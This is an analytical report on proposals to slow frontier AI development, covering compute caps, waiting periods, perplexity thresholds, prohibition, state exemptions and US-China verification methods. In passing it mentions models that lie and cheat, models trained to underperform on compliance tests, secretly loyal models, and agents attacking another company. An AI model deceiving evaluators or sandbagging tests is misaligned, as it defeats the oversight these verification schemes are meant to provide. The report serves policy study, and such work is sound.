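Wherever governments put a fixed cap, better algorithms wear it away. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model as good as one that takes 10^24 operations today would need

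10^24 ÷ 3^t operations after t years

That is about 10^23 after two years. After a little more than four, it is 10^22, where the draft stops requiring approval, and the 16 chips that once needed five years could do the job in under three weeks. A company could also stay just below the cap and train more capable models over time. After three years, 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is above the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bills. Progress is not always so steady. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is thought to have cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

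If governments kept lowering the cap, they would eventually have to police home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both wrong and impractical. Their draft would instead restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered machines, and more efficient AI chips. Companies could not fund, publish or teach any of this work that the coalition classed as prohibited.

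Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it here because a cap on compute alone would not limit progress from research, and because they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. It would still be hard to define which research is restricted. An engineer trying to cut the cost of a medical model might stumble on a method that improves every model. The draft has a procedure for reporting accidental discoveries, but the engineer's employer would have a strong commercial reason not to recognise one.

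Another problem is that the draft restricts training but mostly lets companies keep running their existing models. That was easier to defend in August 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under a cap adopted now, companies could keep such models searching for better algorithms around the clock, unless governments also controlled how the models were used. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and gave it as a reason to act early, since controls on use would be more intrusive than controls on training.

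### Amodei's speed limits

Amodei wants to slow down recursive self-improvement, and in his September essay he proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so they can check training as well as finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He wrote that this pacing "does not mean halting model training".

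The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as also arguing that companies should set voluntary standards before Congress acts, because passing laws takes time. The same article says he would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while the United States slowed down, so Beijing would be invited to cooperate on safety while under controls designed to hold it back.

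On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned to legislation and named five principles for it:

1. Companies must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must have the models tested and audited.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
4. They must observe speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.
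5. They must pace the frontier.

The fourth is the most specific and would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that Amodei compared the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

How much the wait would slow a company depends on how far it has automated its research. If a model could build its successor in 30 days, the company could produce about twelve generations a year without a wait, four with a 60-day wait after each one, and three with a 90-day wait. The company would lose much less if people still needed six months to develop each new model and the previous model could help them in the meantime. The rule would therefore slow ordinary development only a little, but greatly slow a runaway loop of models building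 their successors, which seems to be the intention. It would not limit how much each generation could improve on the last.

Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work. In the same example, this would still allow about eight generations a year. The company has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety and security are not good enough by then. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that the company used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

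Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The company had told investors about a delay of more than a month in a stock-market filing on 26 October, five weeks before it publicly presented the delay as an example to the industry. Tech Trenches accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Its better objection is to the exemption for safety research, because Anthropic decides for itself what qualifies. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, but it would also make the model a better research assistant.

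Amodei proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy for this, and Anthropic has begun working with them. However, thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that risk reports would restrain a company determined to get around them. He thinks a company could fill in any legally required report without meaning it.

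According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who would hold the off-switch. This is a reasonable worry about licences, which give officials wide discretion. A fixed waiting period gives them much less discretion, apart from the power to extend it, which Congress could limit.

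One advantage of the waiting period as an international rule is that China could adopt the same number of days without accepting a cap that kept its companies in second place. But the wait would most restrict whichever country had automated more of its AI research. If that is the United States, Washington would give up more than Beijing, which would find the rule easy to accept.

### OpenAI's capability thresholds

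OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a cap on how much the most advanced AI could improve each year, backed by an international agency with inspection powers. Such a cap requires a way to measure improvement, and OpenAI proposed one in November 2026.

The proposal came in two parts. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on a measure called perplexity and asked other developers to agree on common limits based partly on it. On 30 November the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to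 demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows it a passage it has not trained on, one token at a time, and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A perfect predictor would score 0. Raising e to the power of the score gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives log-perplexity scores on the company's internal code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are standard.

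| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

The range in the last row is his main reason for wanting a limit. He expects powerful new abilities there but doesn't know which, and he thinks AI could speed up research on pretraining as soon as 2027. He wants developers to stop at an agreed score until they have, for example, a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions.

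Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits, because a better algorithm lowers the score even when the company uses no more chips. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a post by a METR employee, speaking for himself, that calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers also track the score during training, so they could stop a run as it neared the limit.

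Comparing one company's score with another's is much harder. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that each model's −ln p values add up to 800. The first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80. The second splits it into 800 and scores 1.00. In OpenAI's table the first would look almost like a frontier model and the second like GPT-3.5. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but companies also test on different texts. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and may do worse on Chinese novels, so American and Chinese negotiators could argue for a long time about what belongs in the test. They would also have to keep the text secret, since a company that trained on it could no longer get a meaningful score. Microsoft's AI chief has said different laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's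 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes the difficulty but believes developers could find a common method if they were open with one another.

A worse problem is that perplexity misses everything a company does after pretraining. thezvi notes that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. Most of the improvement came from post-training and teaching models to reason at length. If governments had set a limit at GPT-4's score in 2023, GPT-5.2 would have been more or less legal. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and wants other tests alongside perplexity, but enforcing the limit would then depend in large part on those tests.

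The measure also doesn't fit the first principle very well. Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, but nobody knows how to work that out from an AI's score at predicting code.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply or what would happen to a company that did not (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The 30 November post suggests that the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the model, but Pachocki's milestone for better monitoring is also undefined. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) also questions whether rivals would keep a voluntary agreement without a government to enforce it. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea"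 whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

In OpenAI's defence, it published scores that help its competitors judge its progress, and a company is badly placed to choose the number that will bind its rivals. Governments would have to supply most of what is missing. But for now, a developer could endorse both principles without changing what it does.

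### The employees' letter and the case for prohibition

Some of the pressure for limits comes from AI company employees, who signed an open letter in July titled "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei later used. The letter had 1,134 signatories, according to Constantin. Their support for a slowdown is worth something as evidence, because employees see models long before the public does and often hold shares that a slowdown would make less valuable. But people who agree that AI should slow down can still disagree about which kind of limit to use and whether slowing is enough.

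Tens of thousands of people have signed a different statement, from October 2025, that calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Scher and colleagues quote these conditions, and wrote their draft agreement to show what such a prohibition could look like.

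Scher and colleagues start their argument from how developers make AI. Engineers do not write a model's goals line by line, and nobody can read its parameters well enough to know what it will do in a new situation. Current models sometimes lie and cheat despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If a much more capable model had the wrong goals, people might not get a second chance to correct them. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. They therefore propose stopping development everywhere, for decades if necessary.

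The 10 percent figure is an opinion, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. This weakens the comparison with nuclear plants, where engineers can estimate the failure rate of a valve. But even a 1 percent chance would be a very large risk.

The draft prohibits superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, so the coalition would assume that any company that breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The company could not defend itself by saying that it only wanted a better chatbot.

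Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason is strong against an American pause that China ignores, but much weaker against a mutual prohibition that both countries can verify, since neither would then build it first. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. If he would, his disagreement with the prohibitionists is mostly about verification and China. If not, his case depends on AI's benefits and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

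The benefits matter a lot to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A long halt could lead to similar losses for many other families. Scher and colleagues would reduce this harm by allowing medical AI and the continued use of existing models. That would preserve some of the benefits, but not those that depend on more capable general systems, and nobody knows how much of the benefit falls in each group.

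Amodei argues that researchers should study dangerous behaviour now, because today's models are capable enough to show it. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Others hope that AI itself will soon do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that a system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and that a stronger one might not be safe to trust with it. They accept that a pause of about five years might help substantially but don't want to rely on it.

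Critics also fear that a prohibition would help authoritarian governments by letting officials track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built superintelligence and managed to control it might leave that power in the hands of one to ten people.

Ending the prohibition could be as difficult as starting it. In the draft, the United States and China can each veto changes to the training limits. A government that expected to lose the race once the limits were raised could keep vetoing an increase even when most scientists thought it safe to continue, and its rival would have to accept that or withdraw.

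## Would governments exempt their own and military projects?

A state exemption is a clause that leaves government, military or intelligence work outside a rule. Suppose the United States and China forbid private companies to train models above 10^25 operations, but the rule doesn't mention the governments' own work. An American developer that wants to go further could move its engineers into a national laboratory, or carry on in its own data centre under a defence contract. A Chinese developer could remain private in name while officials set its research plan. The chips, staff and model would be the same, and so would the danger of losing control of the model.

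A rival would expect this, and the expectation alone could sink the agreement. In the earlier example of two governments facing a shared accident, each holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Suppose Washington is 80 percent sure that Beijing will hold its companies to the limit, but gives even odds that Beijing would then run an exempt project of its own. The chance that China as a whole holds back is

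0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so Washington races. Closer inspection of Chinese companies wouldn't solve this, because even complete certainty about them would raise the figure only to 0.5.

### What existing AI rules leave out

The EU AI Act is binding, but Article 2 already exempts systems marketed or used solely for defence, the armed forces or national security. It makes no difference what kind of organisation does the work, so the exemption covers a private company that builds a targeting system for an army as well as the army itself.

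The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Its treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024), exempts defence more bluntly: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." On national security, a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention", so each government can choose whether to apply it, though its conduct must still respect international law.

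| Activity | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| A system built only for the armed forces | Outside | Outside |
| A system sold to both hospitals and an army | Inside, but the army's use of it is outside | Inside for the civilian uses |
| Research and development before release | Outside, except for tests in real-world conditions | Outside, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

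The second row narrows the exemption considerably, since most frontier models are general products with many civilian customers. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* confirms that a developer cannot escape the law by adding a military customer. The boundary is still unclear in places. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes how hard it is to separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. The third row matters more for a limit on development, because training happens before release.

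These texts are a poor guide to what Washington and Beijing would accept from each other. The EU exempted national security partly because its treaties reserve that subject for the member states, and the Council of Europe (2024) took its defence exemption from its own founding statute. Neither reason applies to two governments negotiating directly. The European rules mainly protect people's rights and safety, which they can still do in hospitals and job centres if armies are exempt. But a mutual limit on dangerous training would fail if a single exempt project went ahead.

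### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American armed forces would have a strong reason to ask for an exemption, because they buy their most capable models from private developers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Its dispute with Anthropic shows that it strongly objects to limits set by others.

The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, insisting that it must be free to use purchased technology for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026 the government told federal contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) says this label was historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

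Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep Anthropic's Claude models out of its systems and stop contractors from using them in defence work, though the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from buying them. A government lawyer had said the Pentagon would finish removing the models by 30 September, according to Outlook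 Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review.

The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it had other suppliers. A mutual limit would apply to all of them, leaving a laboratory of its own as the Pentagon's only alternative. The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. Officials who fear that from an American company will be reluctant to let an agreement with China determine what American companies can supply.

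### China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence industry so that technology, people and money can move in both directions. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s and took charge of the party commission that oversees it in 2017. That year's national AI plan applied it to AI. Chinese officials have used the phrase less in public since the United States began citing it to justify sanctions, but they still call for civilian technology to serve the armed forces.

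It is much harder to establish how far China's armed forces depend on private models, since no Chinese company has fought its defence ministry in open court. A senior American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was aiding China's military and intelligence operations, but this was an accusation by a rival. Reuters had reported in 2024 that Chinese military researchers adapted Llama, a model that Meta let anyone download. An army can use such a model without help from the company that made it.

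Many Americans take China's military-civil fusion to mean that no Chinese developer is really private. If they are right, a rule for private companies would bind Google, but Beijing could exempt Alibaba whenever it chose. Chinese officials can make a similar point about American developers with Pentagon contracts. Neither side would have much reason to trust a limit that applied only to private companies.

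### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some Americans want the government to run frontier development itself. In 2024, a commission recommended to Congress a Manhattan-style programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most tasks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that the government could centralise the work without nationalising any companies. If the government's project took most of the available computing power, nobody else could train at the frontier. That would amount to a ban on private frontier training, but it wouldn't necessarily limit AI development overall.

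*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a range of possible national projects, from backing one favoured developer to merging them all. The government would also tighten export controls and guard model parameters and research secrets. Other countries might reasonably see such a project as a weapons programme, and Katzke and Futerman argue that it would invite an attack. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests that a Manhattan-style project in the United States would do little to bring AGI closer, because private investors are already spending about as much money and effort as they can.

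Other supporters of public ownership care less about beating China than about who controls the technology. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and doesn't want to leave it to oligarchs. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", although he thought this unlikely on the current path.

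A national project has one advantage for a future agreement. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, a government that later wanted to slow down or stop would have fewer developers to coordinate. But officials would first have to want to stop a project they had set up to win.

### Nationalisation by degrees

A government can also gain control gradually. Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies, large public contracts and security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun in AI. The US government owns a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. The Pentagon also threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept government contracts for critical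 goods. Fortune called this "a sort of soft nationalization" (reposted by SoylentNews).

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further by transferring half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. The government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each board. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that Trump liked the general idea of public stakes and said it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Free-market groups object. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control, always on the grounds that the technology is too powerful to leave alone.

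A government with half the votes might be able to slow a company down through its board, without waiting for Congress to pass a licensing law. But it would also bear half the profits lost to the slowdown. Dolan reports that the US government's $10 billion stake in Intel grew to $50 billion in under a year, and a government with similar gains in OpenAI might be reluctant to cap its training. Public ownership would also make an exemption for state projects far more dangerous, because the exemption could cover most frontier AI development in America if companies half-owned by the government counted as state projects.

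### A joint international laboratory

The proposals that deal with state exemptions most directly would have governments work together in one laboratory and ban frontier training everywhere else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would make a single international body the only organisation allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. A defence ministry that trained its own frontier model would break the rule just as a company would. Members would have to monitor computing hardware to enforce the ban.

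Rival states have shared big scientific projects before. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose seven funders include the United States, China and Russia. But nobody expects ITER to give one member a sudden military advantage, so its members have much less reason to leave with the results than members of a joint AI project would.

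Other plans start with America's allies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led public-private partnership among allies. It argues that one training site with several decision-makers would probably be safer and less open to misuse. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is the most detailed. The United States and eight allies would found the project, hire one or more existing developers to do the work, and ban frontier training outside it. Leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches for the data centres, to stop Washington from seizing the project once it succeeded.

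MacAskill would encourage China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes Washington would refuse. The voting rules show what Beijing would be joining:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other members | 23% |

Countries vote in proportion to their equity, so the United States could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's parameters, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together hold 67 percent, just above the threshold, so China could not block a major decision on which they agreed, even if it bought the entire 23 percent on sale and won over every country with a share of the reserved 10 percent.

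Beijing would probably see MacAskill's project as an American one with foreign investors. If China stopped its own frontier training, it could stay outside the project and still receive some equity and cheap access to the models, but it would then depend on a rival for the technology. MacAskill acknowledges that China is less likely to join his project than one led by the United Nations, and that this could lead to racing or conflict.

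He modelled the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium of the 1960s. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that the United States backed a global satellite system partly to win the space race against the Soviet Union. The Soviets and their allies set up their own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second communications network did little harm, but the plan is meant to prevent a second AGI project.

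### Fewer projects, more concentrated power

If each country had only one project, its rivals would have fewer developers to monitor. No domestic competitor would press the project to cut corners, and government security might make its models harder to steal. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) takes these arguments seriously but finds that several could go either way. Pooling computing power could give the United States a larger lead and more time for caution, unless China pooled its own in response. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it harder to pause, and centralising might prompt China to try harder to steal the project's models.

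The paper tentatively concludes that centralising AI development in one project would do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. With no competing laboratories, fewer outside experts could spot wrongdoing, such as a model trained to be secretly loyal to a small group. The project would also have little commercial reason to share its best systems with anyone. Written checks might help, but the leaders of a powerful enough project could ignore them.

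*Keep the Future Human* points out that private ownership can concentrate power too. Nobody elected the executives of Anthropic or OpenAI, and the Pentagon has a fair point that a supplier shouldn't decide military policy. But because Anthropic was a separate company, it could refuse to support mass surveillance and defend its refusal in court, whereas the head of a government laboratory who refused could simply be fired.

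A state project would also be harder to monitor. Much of what outsiders know about frontier AI comes from the companies and their staff. OpenAI published an account of how its agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed its training delay to investors, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter asking for a slower pace. Staff on a classified project could go to prison for similar disclosures. A rival might know that the project existed and where its buildings were, but not what it was training.

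An agreement could avoid much of this by limiting training regardless of who owns the chips, while letting the armed forces use any model trained within the limit. They would keep most of what they buy now, and other promises, such as the reported Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions, could govern how they use these models. They would lose the option of building a secret model better than any on the market. Each government would also have to let its rival inspect military data centres, which would be much harder to accept than inspections of a private company.

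## How could each side check the other's companies?

A limit on training is worth little to a government that can't tell whether its rival's developers are keeping to it. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which Vance was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The two governments have not agreed on any way to check whether the other's developers are complying. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that September's dialogue and incident channel include no verification or enforcement.

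### Four facts behind one promise

Suppose China promises that no company on its territory has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations in the past year. An American official can't check that promise directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits promises of this kind into four smaller claims that inspectors could check.

| What must be true | Possible evidence | How a company could make it false |
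|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs happened as described | Training records and chip logs | Reporting a run of 2 × 10^25 operations as 8 × 10^24 |
| Declared models meet the rule's requirements | Tests of the model, its data and its code | Training the model to do badly on the test |
| Known data centres did no undeclared work | Power use, network traffic and chip logs | Running a second project on the same chips |
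| Nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips | Chip sales, satellite pictures, informants and spies | Building a secret site |

Undeclared work is harder to check than declared work, because a company can hand over perfect records of what it declares and still hide the rest. Baker and colleagues also warn that if governments choose the wrong number to check, inspectors could confirm it beyond doubt and the danger would remain.

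On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out three complementary approaches to checking such claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements will require more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry. The paper, published by the Safe AI Forum, has twelve authors, including American, Chinese and European researchers. This mix matters because Beijing would have good reason to distrust a system that only Americans had designed. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to research together.

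The methods that other researchers have worked out in more detail fit fairly well under the three names.

| Approach | Where the evidence comes from | What the rival learns | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Inspectors, auditors, interviews and whistleblowers | What staff say, what documents show and how a site is laid out | What the chips are computing, and anything the staff conceal | Usable now, with uncertain results |
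| Proof-based | Records that a company cannot secretly change later | Whether declared work matches the company's description | Work that nobody declared | A working prototype for single replies; unproven for frontier training |
| Infrastructure-based | Chips, network cables, power meters and location checks | How much computing a site did and roughly what kind | Sites that nobody knows about | About a year for the simplest checks, longer for the rest |

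### Oversight by people

Oversight starts with a declaration, in which a company tells its government which data centres it has, how many chips are in them and what it used the chips for. The government passes this on. Inspectors then visit, count the chips, read the documents and interview staff separately to see whether their accounts match. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, says that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

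According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A rack of chips training a forbidden model looks just like one answering customers' questions.

People who work on a secret project do know what it is for, so a programme that rewards and protects whistleblowers could reach what an inspector can't see. Suppose each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is

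1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent

With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports a violation is only 18 percent. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that they decide independently when all of them may fear the same police. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. National intelligence agencies could also look for violations without the rival's permission. But their findings are hard for anyone else to verify, and an agency may refuse to publish the evidence that would prove its case in order to protect a source.

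Neither government is well prepared to oversee its own companies, let alone vouch for them. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the main American testing body, a centre in the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. Yet American developers released 59 notable models last year, and British developers released one. China's government has wider powers over companies, but they are spread across several agencies, and many of its best technical experts work in institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or internal logs. The government has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models.

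On 3 December, the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But an auditor hired by the companies themselves would give Beijing little reassurance.

### Proof from training records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for a company to prove what it trained. The method relies on the fact that training changes a model's parameters at every step, so a copy of the parameters from one moment in a run works like a fingerprint of that run.

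1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory.
2. The company keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read a hash of each saved copy. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file and doesn't reveal what the file contains.
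4. For each hash, the company supplies the matching transcript, also in hashed form.
5. The two sides repeat a short stretch of the training securely and check that it produces the parameters the chip saved.

If it does, the chip was doing what the company said. The transcript also shows how much computing the run took, so the company cannot pass off a large run as a small one. Shavit assumes that companies and states will cheat only if they can still appear compliant, so the system has to make it very hard to fake a convincing history.

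Baker and colleagues list better tests for faked code and data among the open problems. Two chips can also round numbers slightly differently, so rerunning a computation may not give exactly the same result even if the company reported it honestly. Inspectors would need to allow some difference, and a dishonest company would try to hide its cheating within that margin.

Shavit's system also depends on chips that can keep trustworthy logs. When he wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The system checks only training, so a company that broke the rule could copy the finished model and run it elsewhere without leaving a trace in these logs.

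Anthropic and several partners have since built FlashProve, a prototype tool that checks a model in use by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular reply came from a particular model (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The developer first publishes a commitment, a sort of fingerprint of the model that doesn't reveal its parameters. Anyone can then check a reply against it.

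The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion for each token:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Commit to the model | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Produce proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Extra computing, compared with an ordinary reply | About 72 times, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

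Proving a reply costs 72 times as much as generating it, so no company would prove every reply. Proving one in a thousand would add only about 7 percent to the total cost, and a company that cheated would still risk being caught if inspectors chose which replies to check after the company had sent them.

A FlashProve proof would let an evaluator confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. It wouldn't show how much computing the developer used to train the model, or whether the developer was running a better one elsewhere. Anthropic claims only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). Mint's *What is FlashProve?* reports that the company has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its products. FlashProve's developers don't guarantee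 that the published method, the formal proofs and the working code match exactly.

Cryptographic proof has supporters in China too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security research centre, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data. Dong also wants AI systems to keep records that reveal any tampering, and wants others besides the developers to hold them.

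### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work without the others. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies), and the other three rely on the machines.

**Security features inside the chip** can keep unapproved software from running and produce a signed record of what the chip did. Confidential computing, a related feature of Nvidia's recent chips, protects data even from the computer's owner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says the technology already works at a limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive, but that highly sensitive ones will need serious investment in security. Beijing might also suspect that Nvidia chips give American intelligence secret access, and Washington might suspect that Huawei chips do the same for Chinese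 intelligence.

**Network taps** copy the data that chips send one another. Inspectors can compare this traffic with what the company says it was doing. Both governments could examine the taps before installing them, and could fit some types to existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would be raw evidence that somebody would still have to analyse.

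**Power meters and other sensors** estimate how much work a data centre did. Inspectors subtract the work that the company declared to look for undeclared work. A month's work by 10,000 chips comes to about 10^25 operations, so a 10 percent error in the estimate would let a company hide 10^24 operations every month, which is the entire cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under a cap of 10^25, the hidden work would take ten months to add up to a forbidden run.

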